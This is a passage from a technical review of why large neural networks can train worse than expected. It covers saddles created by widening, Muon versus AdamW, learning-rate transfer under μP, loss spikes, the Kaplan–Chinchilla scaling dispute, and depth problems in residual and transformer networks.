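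Martinelli and colleagues found these channels from ordinary random starts on every dataset they tried, in both shallow and deep networks. The channels were more common when the target function was rough. The networks were small and were trained on regression tasks. Inside a channel, the largest curvature was higher than at ordinary minima and the smallest was close to zero, so a channel is also a badly conditioned valley. But the final losses in channels were similar to those at ordinary minima. A network in a channel would therefore look converged when it wasn't, though further training would not usually reduce its loss much.

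Petzka and Sminchisescu showed that widening a network by duplicating a unit can turn a bad minimum into a family of points with the same loss, some of them minima and some saddles. In *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Ding, Li and Sun (2026) classified most of the possible outcomes for a critical point when the network gets wider, for networks with one hidden layer, a smooth activation, a single output and squared error.

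They examine what two copies of a unit can do that the original could not. Suppose the copies share the outgoing weight equally, and their incoming weights move by small amounts δ and −δ. The first-order effects cancel, leaving a change in the loss of ½δᵀMδ, where M is the split unit's share of the residual part of the Hessian. If M has a negative eigenvalue, some choice of δ lowers the loss, so the point is a saddle.

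| Critical point of the narrow network | Points of the widened network |
|---|---|
| Saddle | All saddles |
| Minimum, M has positive and negative eigenvalues | All saddles |
| Minimum, all eigenvalues of M positive | Minima if every copy's share is positive, otherwise saddles |
| Minimum, all eigenvalues of M negative | Minima if one share is positive and the rest negative, otherwise saddles |
| Minimum, unit's output unaffected by small weight changes | All minima |

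For minima, the table assumes a loss above zero. In the last row, widening creates no path to lower loss, which resembles the dead ReLU unit of the previous section. Apart from that case and a few borderline ones, widening a network at a bad minimum creates saddles with the same loss, and widening it at a saddle never produces a minimum. This makes it less likely that large networks stall because they have more places to get stuck. But Ding and colleagues describe only the loss surface around solutions copied from a smaller network, and a randomly initialised network may never come near one.

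In experiments, these saddles seem to interfere little with training. When Martinelli and colleagues trained very small networks without biases, 10% to 30% of runs ended at minima with duplicated units, but such minima almost disappeared when the networks had biases.

### Do curvature-aware optimisers help language models?

If ill-conditioning holds large networks back, optimisers that correct for it should help, and help larger networks more. The standard optimiser for language models has long been AdamW, which is Adam with weight decay. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent slopes. This corrects unequal curvature only if the steep and flat directions line up with individual weights. In the valley 50(v + w)² + 0.005(v − w)², the slopes for v and w are almost identical, so AdamW rescales both steps about equally and leaves the unequal curvature uncorrected.

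Newer optimisers work on a layer's whole table of weights at once. Muon, the best known, takes a running average of the slopes for the layer and splits it into independent patterns, whose strengths are called singular values. It then makes all the strengths about equal, so that a pattern 10,000 times weaker than another gets a step of about the same size. Muon does not measure curvature, but it is closely related to Shampoo, an older optimiser that approximates the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian.

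Abreu and colleagues tested how much better an optimiser could do with the full Gauss-Newton part. They trained language models with 45 million and 150 million parameters, using batches so large that increasing them further would not have saved steps. The full method reached a loss of 3.25 in 54 steps, against 292 for SOAP, a strong optimiser related to Shampoo. A version that ignored interactions between layers needed 78 steps, so most of the useful information was within layers. Each of these steps takes a lot of computation, because it involves solving a minimisation problem with many steps of Muon. The result shows that uneven curvature adds many steps to language model training, but not that anyone can yet avoid them without heavy computation.

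Researchers disagree about how model size affects the practical optimisers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven optimisers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each one separately. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data as Muon and SOAP in the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion parameters. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. However, the advantage over AdamW grew when a model of fixed size was trained on more data.

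Many earlier claims of a twofold gain have been attributed to poorly tuned baselines, since changing only the learning rate in a popular AdamW recipe made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. *Muon* (2025), for instance, reports that Muon needs about half the computation of AdamW and that the gain rises slightly with model size, but it reused AdamW's settings for Muon with a scaling factor.

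The gain may shrink because of how the settings are chosen. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by rules based on network size. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo then kept an advantage of nearly 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without these rules, the advantage quickly vanished as the models grew. In *T-MUON* (2026), learning rates were chosen on small models and carried over to larger ones, and Muon's lead over AdamW in loss fell from 0.149 at 60 million parameters to 0.081 at 130 million and 0.027 at 350 million.

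Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, recovered part of the gain in another way, by holding the overall size of each weight table constant during training. The learning rate then directly sets how far the table's direction turns at each step. At 1.2 billion parameters, this raised Muon's advantage from about 10% to between 20% and 30%, and the advantage grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, the modified Muon finished with a loss 0.04 below AdamW's, although the team chose the settings for both runs by hand. The predicted reversal at 7 billion parameters therefore did not appear in this version of Muon.

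Results on larger models are similar. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared the optimisers on models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, of which 3 billion and 8 billion respectively are active for each token. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the usual batch size and kept improving with larger batches, while AdamW did not. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon. It also tracked the singular values in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. In some late layers they shrank almost in inverse proportion to model size, so the largest models may need a more precise version of Muon's calculation that takes more compute.

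That extra calculation can cancel the benefit. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon beat AdamW in every comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when they were compared by training time, because Muon's own arithmetic took up more than half of that time. Wen, Hall and colleagues report that a good implementation keeps the overhead below 10%.

These gains are small in terms of loss. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, 1.4 times as much data at 100 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.02. A large language model that ended several tenths above its predicted loss would have a much bigger problem than the one Muon corrects. In the comparisons with the most careful settings, Muon's advantage also held steady or shrank as models grew, whereas it should grow if worsening conditioning were causing a stall. This evidence is only indirect, because Muon corrects the unevenness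 only approximately and only within each layer, and the Gauss-Newton experiments, which corrected more of it, stopped at 150 million parameters.

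## Training settings that suit a small network and fail a large one

Muon's advantage over AdamW in larger models depended on how researchers set the learning rate. A learning rate that works well in a small network is often too high for a much wider one, so reusing it can produce an apparent error floor.

### A trend that broke at the next size

A clear example is the widest image classifier in *On the Difficulty of Extrapolation with NN Scaling*, whose loss was far above the trend of the narrower ones. All of Luke Metz's networks had three hidden layers. Metz chose the settings on networks with widths of 64, 128 and 256, and settled on Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003. Every network then received 30,000 updates on batches of 128 ImageNet photographs, which is about three passes through the training set. The trend across the first eight networks was

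loss = 7.0 − 0.275 × log(width)

This line can't continue forever, because it would eventually give a negative loss, but the predicted loss was still well above zero at the width where it failed.

To find the cause, Metz trained networks of 12 sizes with 12 learning rates and three random starts for each combination, 432 runs in all. The best learning rate fell with width, roughly as a power law. With a lower rate, the widest networks came close to the loss the line predicted.

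A learning rate held fixed as networks get wider can seem harmless at several widths before it fails. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that loss rises gradually below the best learning rate but sharply above it, because training becomes unstable. A rate somewhat above the best may be just below the unstable range at one width and well inside it at the next.

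Metz warns that correcting the learning rate does not guarantee success at the next size, since people also choose schedules, starting weights and numerical precision on small models. Like Hestness and colleagues before, Metz suggests treating any departure from the power law as a sign that some setting is wrong. This is sensible advice for engineers, but anyone who always followed it could never identify a real error floor. A fair test needs a stopping point, such as the end of a search over learning rates as wide as Metz's.

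### Why the rate has to fall as width grows

A hidden unit adds up n products, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where n is the width of the layer below. If δ is the slope of the loss with respect to this total, the slope with respect to the weight wᵢ is δxᵢ. Adam divides each slope by its typical size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, in the direction opposite to δxᵢ. If δ is positive, each product wᵢxᵢ therefore falls by about η|xᵢ|. All n changes have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling:

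change in the total ≈ η × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|) ≈ ηn

when the inputs have a size of about 1.

At Metz's learning rate of 0.0003, one step changes the total by about 0.08 at a width of 256 and by about 8 at a width of 25,600. The total starts at about 1 in size at either width, so the change is small in the narrow network but about eight times the starting total in the wide one. The starting total doesn't grow with width because the starting weights have random signs, so their n products mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. The usual initialisation offsets that growth by making the weights about 1/√n in size. To keep the change from one step the same at every width, η has to fall as 1/n.

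Dividing the learning rate by n in every layer would also mean that the embeddings of a very wide model hardly learn. The embedding layer, a language model's first layer, is a table that holds n numbers for each token. The model looks up these numbers without summing across the width, so with a learning rate of η each number changes by about η per step, however wide the model is. Dividing the rate by n shrinks that change to about η/n.

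### Rules that carry settings from small models to large ones

Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, gives each type of layer its own rule. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) derived the rules by requiring every layer to learn as fast as it can without its outputs growing as the network gets wider. The rules for Adam are as follows.

| Weights | Variance at the start, usual rule | Variance at the start, μP | Learning rate, μP |
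|---|---|---|---|
| Input or embedding | Same at every width | Same at every width | Same at every width |
| Hidden | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n |
| Output | Proportional to 1/n | Proportional to 1/n² | Proportional to 1/n |

The usual rule uses a single learning rate for all layers, which the experimenter chooses. Under μP, the output weights start smaller because training aligns the hidden units' activity with them, and the products of the two then no longer cancel when summed. Plain gradient descent needs different learning rates because its steps depend on the size of the gradients, which also changes with width.

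With these rules, an experimenter can tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues showed why copying fails without them. When they trained image classifiers with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 using gradient descent, the best learning rate shifted by about a factor of ten between widths of 256 and 8,192. The narrowest network's best rate gave very poor results in the widest, where training sometimes diverged, meaning the loss grew out of control. Under μP, the best rate barely changed with width.

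They then tried the method on language models. BERT-large, a 350-million-parameter model, reached a test loss of 1.683 with settings tuned on a 13-million-parameter model, against 1.731 with the published settings. Copying the small model's settings without μP made training diverge. For a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, they tuned the settings on a 40-million-parameter model, using 7% as much compute as the main run. The large model's loss was 1.98, compared with 2.03 when they repeated the original recipe. This comparison is imperfect because the repeated run mistakenly used an older way of encoding token positions, and the μP model needed higher numerical precision to stop it diverging.

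Yang and colleagues found that, with the usual rules and a high learning rate, wider transformers had a higher training loss. With a low rate, wider models did better until the trend failed at a width of 2,048. The researchers also used μP to train four-layer transformers with widths from 256 to 32,768 on GPT-3's data, with the same settings for every width. Apart from one brief stretch, wider models matched or beat narrower ones throughout training, though each width had only one run.

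Retuning a single learning rate does not always recover the full benefit of width. A transformer of width 8,192 with the standard parametrisation still did worse than its μP counterpart after such tuning. The learning rate had to be low enough to stop the output from growing too large, and at that rate the embeddings learned too little.

The rules can also translate settings from a large model to a small one. When a model with 6 billion parameters repeatedly diverged during training, Yang and colleagues translated its settings to a 100-million-parameter model, which also diverged. Retuning the small model solved the problem. This is strong evidence that the settings caused the failure, rather than the number of parameters.

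### Disagreement about why the rules work

The derivation of the 1/n rule followed a single training example, but in practice each step averages over a batch. In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) argue that this averaging soon undermines the rule. An example's own contribution to the step lines up fully with its inputs. Each other example's contribution lines up with those inputs only by chance, about 1/√n as strongly, but across B examples these chance effects add up to roughly √(B/n). When B is much larger than n, they dominate. The batches in these experiments held about a million tokens, and the networks were at most 2,048 units wide.

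Measurements during language-model training agreed with this argument. μP's assumption held only briefly at the start of training. After that, changing a layer's weights by a given percentage changed its outputs by about the same percentage at every width, so wide and narrow networks needed the same percentage change in weights per step.

Weight decay can affect how well a learning rate tuned on a small network works on a larger one. With AdamW, updates make the weights grow and decay shrinks them, until the two effects balance. The percentage change in the weights per step is then proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. If a network is 16 times wider, μP divides η by 16, which would make the percentage change four times smaller. Multiplying λ by 16 restores it. Kosson and colleagues found that learning rates carried over well when they scaled weight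 decay in this way and poorly when they left it unchanged.

On this account, μP mostly has the effect of lengthening the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. An exponential warm-up without μP's scaling worked almost as well, although it was less stable at high learning rates. A longer linear warm-up did not help enough. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) also cites several studies in which μP helped mainly early in training and needed adjusted weight decay to help for longer.

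Kalra and Barkeshli trace the benefit to the embedding layer instead. They compared μP with a scheme that divides every layer's learning rate by width, and tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between the two. Raising the embedding layer's learning rate to its μP value was enough to remove the instabilities and match full μP. Lowering that layer's rate within μP brought the instabilities back. Surprisingly, a layer can destabilise training by learning too slowly, and they do not fully explain why.

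In their most stable schemes, learning rates transferred well even without weight decay, which contradicts the idea that weight decay is indispensable. However, their runs were about half as long as those of Kosson and colleagues, and weight decay matters more later in training. They also used only one random start for each configuration and models of up to about a billion parameters. Both teams agree that much of μP is unnecessary, and neither result suggests that one set of learning rates suits every width.

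### Depth, batch size and longer training

Developers rarely enlarge only the width. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, found that learning rates also failed to transfer when they changed the batch size or the length of training. They correct for this by multiplying the learning rate by √κ when the batch grows by a factor κ, and dividing it by √κ when training lasts κ times as many steps with the same batch size. A rate tuned on short runs is therefore about ten times too high for a run 100 times longer, even if the network stays the same size. Earlier measurements they cite put the exponent between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the size of the model, compared with 0.5 for a square root.

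Learning rates are harder to transfer when the depth of a network changes. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 result that the learning rate has to fall in proportion to depth^(−3/2), so doubling the number of layers cuts it by a factor of 2.8. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also scale down each layer's contribution as layers are added, and their learning rates then transferred across depth.

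Researchers tuned settings on a model with 50 million parameters, trained on 1.6 billion tokens, then used them unchanged in runs with up to about 600 times as much computation. With settings tuned separately for each type of component, the small model reached a given loss 2.3 times faster than with the best shared settings. The large model reached a given loss only about 1.3 times faster. The researchers don't know whether the advantage shrank because the settings transferred imperfectly or because separate tuning matters less in large models.

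### Loss spikes and runs that diverge

Even when the training settings are good on average, a large language model's loss sometimes jumps. Most of these loss spikes are brief, but some leave the model permanently worse.

One cause of loss spikes is that Adam can be slow to respond when slopes change. It estimates the typical size of each slope from a running average of squared slopes, and a setting called β₂ determines how much of the old average it keeps at each step. With β₂ = 0.999, an old value takes about 700 steps to lose half its weight. If the slopes stay small for a while, the average shrinks and Adam takes larger steps relative to the slopes. These steps can overshoot in steep directions, as in the ill-conditioned valley, before the average catches up. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports this sequence before all seven spikes in a small transformer,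 and found that a lower β₂ reduced the spikes. But small batches give noisy slopes, which need more averaging and therefore a higher β₂.

The usual remedy for a spike is to go back to a saved copy of the model and continue from there. According to *COPUS* (2026), Google had about 20 spikes while training PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Each time, it went back about 100 steps and skipped the data that had preceded the spike. Meta lowered the learning rate before restarting the training of its OPT models. More recent teams, including the developers of *K2-V2* (2025), ignore narrow spikes and go back only when a spike is wide.

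*K2-Horizon* (2026) gives unusually full records for a family of open models, two of which use only some of their parameters for each token. A rollback here means going back more than 250 steps.

| Parameters | Training steps | Rollbacks | Rollbacks per 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 1 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 43 | 3.9 |
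| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 13 | 1.2 |
| 36 billion (4 billion active) | 1.1 million | 5 | 0.5 |
| 375 billion (23 billion active), first phase | 210,000 | 29 | 13.8 |
| 375 billion (23 billion active), second phase | 240,000 | 11 | 4.6 |

The largest model was the least stable, but the 7-billion-parameter model needed more rollbacks than the 32-billion-parameter one, so size alone does not determine stability. The learning-rate schedule seems to affect when spikes occur. In the smallest model, whose learning rate fell during training, 91% of spikes came in the first 40% of the run. The other models kept their highest learning rate throughout, and their spikes were spread much more evenly.

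The spikes also left no visible error floor. Four of the models, with 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, were trained on the same collection of text. Their loss curves nearly coincided when divided by their final values, including the curve for the 7-billion-parameter model, which had 43 rollbacks.

Slower failures are more dangerous because they appear late in training. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the Chinchilla amount. Two runs with different learning rates had nearly identical losses for most of training, but then the loss in the higher-rate run began to climb and never recovered.

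They traced such failures to the last layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Adam's updates gradually push all the scores up or down together. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference, because only the gaps between scores affect the probabilities. But computers usually train these models with 16-bit numbers, which are spaced further apart the larger they get. In the common bfloat16 format, neighbouring numbers near 300 are 2 apart, so scores of 300 and 300.9 both become 300. The two tokens then get the same probability, when one should be about two and a half times as likely as the other.

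Training failed earlier at lower precision, and calculating the last layer with 32-bit numbers prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues also prevented it by training that layer using gradient descent with momentum, which does not push the scores in a common direction. Z-loss, a standard penalty on large scores, also reduced the rounding error. Skipping the batches that triggered fast spikes only delayed the next spike. These experiments imitate the instability of larger models but don't measure it directly, because they used models with at most 1.4 billion parameters at deliberately high learning rates.

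### Settings that made size look too valuable

Badly chosen settings can also make small networks perform worse than they should, so that increasing the size looks more useful than it is. This explains much of the disagreement between Kaplan and Hoffmann over how much to enlarge a model as computation increases. Both estimated the exponent a in C^a, where C is the amount of computation and the best number of parameters grows in proportion to C^a. Kaplan's original estimate was 0.88 and Hoffmann's was about 0.5. With ten times the computation, the best model would be 7.6 times larger by Kaplan's estimate and 3.2 times larger by Hoffmann's.

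Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which Kaplan had not adjusted to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this with over 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed one thing at a time on two collections of web text.

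| Cumulative change | Value of a, RefinedWeb | Value of a, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorten the warm-up for smaller models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and β₂ for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

Omitting the last layer from the count understated the computation by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. The warm-up was fixed at 1.57 billion tokens, which for some small compute budgets was at least as long as the entire best run. Only very small models could finish the warm-up on those budgets, so the estimated best model size started too low and then rose too steeply as the budget grew. The fixed batch size of about 520,000 tokens caused a similar problem, because it left small models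 with only a few hundred updates.

Hoffmann's own explanation accounts for only a small part of the gap. Matching the decay to each run changed a by about 0.03, and the last row of the table agrees with Hoffmann's value without any decay. But a well-matched decay did lower the loss substantially, even at the largest budgets, so a comparison between sizes is unfair if some models finish their decay and others stop partway through. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tried 4,842 schedules at five lengths of training, and the best schedule for a short run was never the beginning of the best one for a longer run. A large model's loss halfway through a long run is a poor guide to the loss it could have reached in a run half as long.

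*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes more of the disagreement to how Kaplan counted parameters. It used Hoffmann's formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan trained, excluded embedding parameters as Kaplan did, and obtained values of *a* close to the 0.73 Kaplan reported after correcting for batch size. The simulation included no training failures, so counting alone can produce much of the disagreement, although the warm-up also contributed in Porian and colleagues' experiments.

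Kaplan's mistaken result influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which by Hoffmann's estimate had too many parameters for the amount of text they were trained on. Chinchilla then outperformed larger models trained with similar amounts of computation.

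## Why adding layers can raise training error

The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets deeper. Depth also makes training difficult in another way, because small effects in each layer multiply as signals pass forward through the network and gradients pass back.

### How signals vanish or explode

Take a chain of 100 layers with one unit each and no activation function. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight, so the output is

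w₁₀₀ × w₉₉ × … × w₂ × w₁ × x

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient of the loss by the network's weights in reverse order, from the last layer to the first. In a 100-layer network with one weight per layer, if every weight is 0.9, the gradient shrinks to 0.9^100, or about 0.00003 of its original size. If every weight is 1.1, it grows by a factor of 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000. Over ten layers, the same weights give factors of only 0.35 and 2.6, which is why shallow networks can still train with them.

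The slope shrinks or grows by the same factors as it passes back through the layers. With weights of 0.9, the slope is close to zero by the time it reaches the first layers, so gradient descent barely changes them. This is called the vanishing gradient problem. With weights of 1.1, the slopes at the first layers are enormous and training becomes unstable, which is called the exploding gradient problem.

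In a real layer, the factor is a table of numbers that stretches some combinations of inputs and shrinks others, and it includes the slope of the activation function. The logistic sigmoid's slope is never above 0.25, so ten sigmoid layers shrink the gradient at least a millionfold unless large weights make up for it.

By 2015 researchers had two good remedies. They chose the spread of the starting weights so that the average factor began near 1. They also used batch normalisation, which keeps signals at a steady size during training by rescaling each unit's totals across a batch to a standard mean and variance. These remedies let networks with tens of layers start to learn.

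### The degradation result

Kaiming He and colleagues used both remedies, but deeper networks still trained worse. They built "plain" networks, which stack one layer on another, with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers, and trained each for 64,000 updates on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The 56-layer network ended with higher training and test errors than the 20-layer one. With 110 layers, the error was above 60%, compared with 90% for random guessing among the ten categories.

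"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" shows the results for 20 and 56 layers only as curves, but it gives test errors for a similar comparison on ImageNet. Deepening a plain network from 18 to 34 layers raised the test error from 27.94% to 28.54%, and the deeper network had the higher training error throughout training.

Overfitting could not explain the higher test error, because training error rose too. By the copying argument, the extra training error was optimisation error. Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were an unlikely cause, since batch normalisation preserved the signals and the gradients they measured had not shrunk towards zero. Training three times as long did not remove the problem. They suggested that deep plain networks might converge exponentially slowly, and left the reason to later work.

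*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) reports that, in simplified versions of these networks, going from 32 to 44 plain layers raised the average training loss from 0.13 to 0.46. But the 44-layer network needed a learning rate ten times lower, because higher ones did not work, and every network trained for the same number of epochs. Some of the difference could therefore come from slower training.

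### What a residual connection changes

The remedy that He and colleagues proposed was to add each block's input to its output. If a block of two or three layers computes F(x), the network passes on

F(x) + x

so the block has to learn only the difference between its input and the desired output. To pass a signal of n numbers through unchanged, a plain layer must learn a table of n × n weights with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. A residual block does it with all its weights at zero. The connection adds no parameters.

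Skip connections also change the product of layer factors, because a block whose own factor is f contributes 1 + f. If f is 0.1 in half of 100 blocks and −0.1 in the other half, the product is 0.99^50, or about 0.6. Without the connections, the same factors would shrink the signal to 10^(−100) of its original size. Signals can still explode, because 100 blocks with f = 0.1 multiply them by nearly 14,000.

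With residual connections, the 34-layer ImageNet network had an error of 25.03%, compared with 27.88% for the 18-layer network, and its training error was also lower. A 152-layer network had an error of 21.43%. On CIFAR-10, error fell steadily as depth increased to 110 layers.

| Layers | Parameters | Test error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.27 million | 8.75% |
| 32 | 0.46 million | 7.51% |
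| 44 | 0.66 million | 7.17% |
| 56 | 0.85 million | 6.97% |
| 110 | 1.7 million | 6.43% |
| 1,202 | 19.4 million | 7.93% |

The rise in the last row has a different cause from the rise in the plain networks. The 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty to a training error below 0.1%, similar to that of the 110-layer network, and He and colleagues attributed its higher test error to overfitting.

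In the plots in *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017), loss surfaces change abruptly from nearly convex to chaotic once networks are deep enough, and residual connections prevent this change. The plots show only two dimensions of surfaces that have a huge number of them, so they illustrate the difficulty of training deep networks more than they explain it.

Kaiming He and colleagues also noticed that each layer changed the signal less in deeper residual networks. This is harmless if the many small changes add up to something useful, but in large language models many of these changes seem to add little.

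### Language-model layers that contribute little

A transformer is a stack of residual blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Most large language models use Pre-Norm, which rescales a copy of the stream to a standard size as input to each block and leaves the stream itself unchanged. The original transformer used Post-Norm, which rescales the stream itself after each addition and is harder to train at great depth.

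Pre-Norm scales the input to every block to the same size, so early and late blocks produce outputs of about the same size. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives from this that the variance of the residual stream grows in proportion to the number of blocks. If each block adds an independent contribution of size 1, the stream has a size of about √k after k blocks. The next block then changes it by about 1/√k of its size, which is a half after four blocks and a tenth after 100.

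Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this growth in variance makes nearly half the layers in current models less effective than expected. They removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models, without retraining, and tested the models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th usually made little difference. In BERT-Large, which uses Post-Norm, the late layers mattered most and the early ones least. They found the same contrast between two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where the normalisation was. Their theory puts the growth between linear and exponential, and in the exponential case the late blocks pass the signal through almost unchanged.

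*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) reports that Llama-2-70B could lose up to roughly half its layers, with a little retraining, before its question-answering performance collapsed. But answering multiple-choice questions may not require every layer. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing layers harms test-time scaling, the improvement models get from using more computation on each answer.

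Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, estimated how much depth contributes to the loss. They split the parameter term of the Chinchilla formula into one term for width and one for depth, and fitted the result to about 200 of Hoffmann's runs. The depth term fell roughly as 1/depth (the fitted exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3), so doubling the number of layers about halves that term.

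One proposed explanation for the small gains from depth is that layers average out each other's errors. If many layers make similar corrections with independent errors, the average squared error falls as 1/depth. In a layer-by-layer analysis of the Pythia models, the middle layers each turned the residual stream by a small angle that shrank as models got deeper, and successive changes were only weakly related. This fits averaging better than a smooth sequence of steps or a hierarchy in which each layer builds on the last. Averaging uses depth inefficiently, but under this formula more layers always lower the loss, so it can explain why gains from depth are small but not why error would rise.

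### Fixes for deep transformers

Sun and colleagues' remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, divides the normalised input of the k-th layer by √k, which slows the growth of the residual stream. In a 130-million-parameter model, it kept the variance of the last layer's output near 25, compared with up to 175 under ordinary Pre-Norm. It also lowered perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, from 26.73 to 25.76 in that model and from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-parameter model, reducing the loss by about 0.04 and 0.08. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss was 2.50 with LayerNorm Scaling and 2.69 without it.

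It is less certain that LayerNorm Scaling works by making late layers more useful. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that it did not improve the use of depth on three measures, and found evidence that it moved computation towards earlier layers. Starting with a shallow model and adding layers during training did increase the use of later layers, at both 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

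In the most direct test of depth, the standard methods failed in a way that resembles the 2015 result. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) fixed a language model's width at 128 and increased its depth from 48 to 512 layers, which raised the parameter count from 18 million to 111 million. Every model trained on up to 2.6 billion tokens, or about 23 per parameter for the deepest model. No text was repeated, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation for any rise in loss.

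When all the methods used the same learning rate, Post-Norm diverged at 192 layers and above. LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, as did Peri-Norm, which normalises the input and output of each block. Pre-Norm stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. DeepNet, a method designed for very deep transformers, improved with each increase in depth but had a higher loss than LayerRoPE, Srivastava and Kanan's method.

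Srivastava and Kanan then searched for the best learning rate for each method at each depth. LayerNorm Scaling and Peri-Norm still got worse beyond 96 layers. Post-Norm now trained at up to 256 layers, but did much worse at 384 and diverged at every learning rate at 512. They do not list Pre-Norm among the methods that still broke down, so the shared learning rate may have caused its earlier setback. The other three methods' failures are better evidence that depth itself is a problem, but the search used only one random start for each setting, and the networks were far narrower than those used in practice.

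LayerRoPE lets the residual stream grow but controls how strongly each block reads from and writes to it. A few learned numbers set how these strengths change with depth. In trained models, the blocks read less and wrote more, which made the stream's variance 4 to 100 times larger than under the method LayerRoPE modified. Loss fell almost steadily as depth increased to 512 layers. At 1.3 billion parameters, LayerRoPE reached Pre-Norm's final loss with an estimated 3.4 times less computation. At 6.7 billion, after a short run with a shared learning rate, its loss was 2.377, compared with 2.464 for LayerNorm Scaling and 2.545 for Pre-Norm.

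The advantage could be smaller in ordinary practice, because none of these runs used weight decay or gradient clipping (a limit on the size of each update), which most developers use to keep training stable. But a method that enlarges the stream succeeded, which suggests that the stream's growth is not harmful in itself.

Other recent work still tries to limit that growth. *KiteNorm* (2026) returns to Post-Norm with several constraints on variance and reports that this improves stability as depth increases in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) phases in the layers' contributions during training. Its advantage over the other methods tested grew with depth, and its models had almost no loss spikes. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) confirms that layers become less effective and more redundant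 as models of fixed width get deeper. The remedies treat the residual stream differently, but they all change how deep networks train without relying on extra data.

### A power law that stops at twelve layers

Transformers that model quantum systems provide a useful test, because the lowest possible error is known to be zero. *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States* (Rende, Sinibaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports on transformers trained to find the lowest-energy state of grids of interacting spins, the tiny magnets in a magnetic material. The network receives an arrangement of spins and outputs a number that determines that arrangement's probability. Training lowers the average energy using arrangements sampled from the network's current probabilities, so there is no fixed dataset to overfit.

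They measured accuracy with the V-score,

V = N × (variance of the energy) / (average energy)²

where N here is the number of spins. In the exact lowest-energy state, the energy has no variance and V is zero. As they increased the number of layers from two to eight, V fell as a power of the training computation. The exponent ranged from 1.29 for the easiest of four systems to 0.40 for the hardest, so doubling the computation reduced V by 59% in the first and 24% in the second. Runs on grids of different sizes fell on the same line after rescaling.

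Rende and colleagues then trained networks with up to 20 layers on a grid of 12 × 12 spins. V began to level off beyond 12 layers. They considered three explanations: the architecture could not represent the state more accurately, each training step used too few samples, or the optimiser failed to find good enough weights. They tested the second by raising the number of samples per step from 16,384 to 20,480. V levelled off with either number of samples, so they concluded that sampling was probably not the main cause, and they suspect the optimiser instead.

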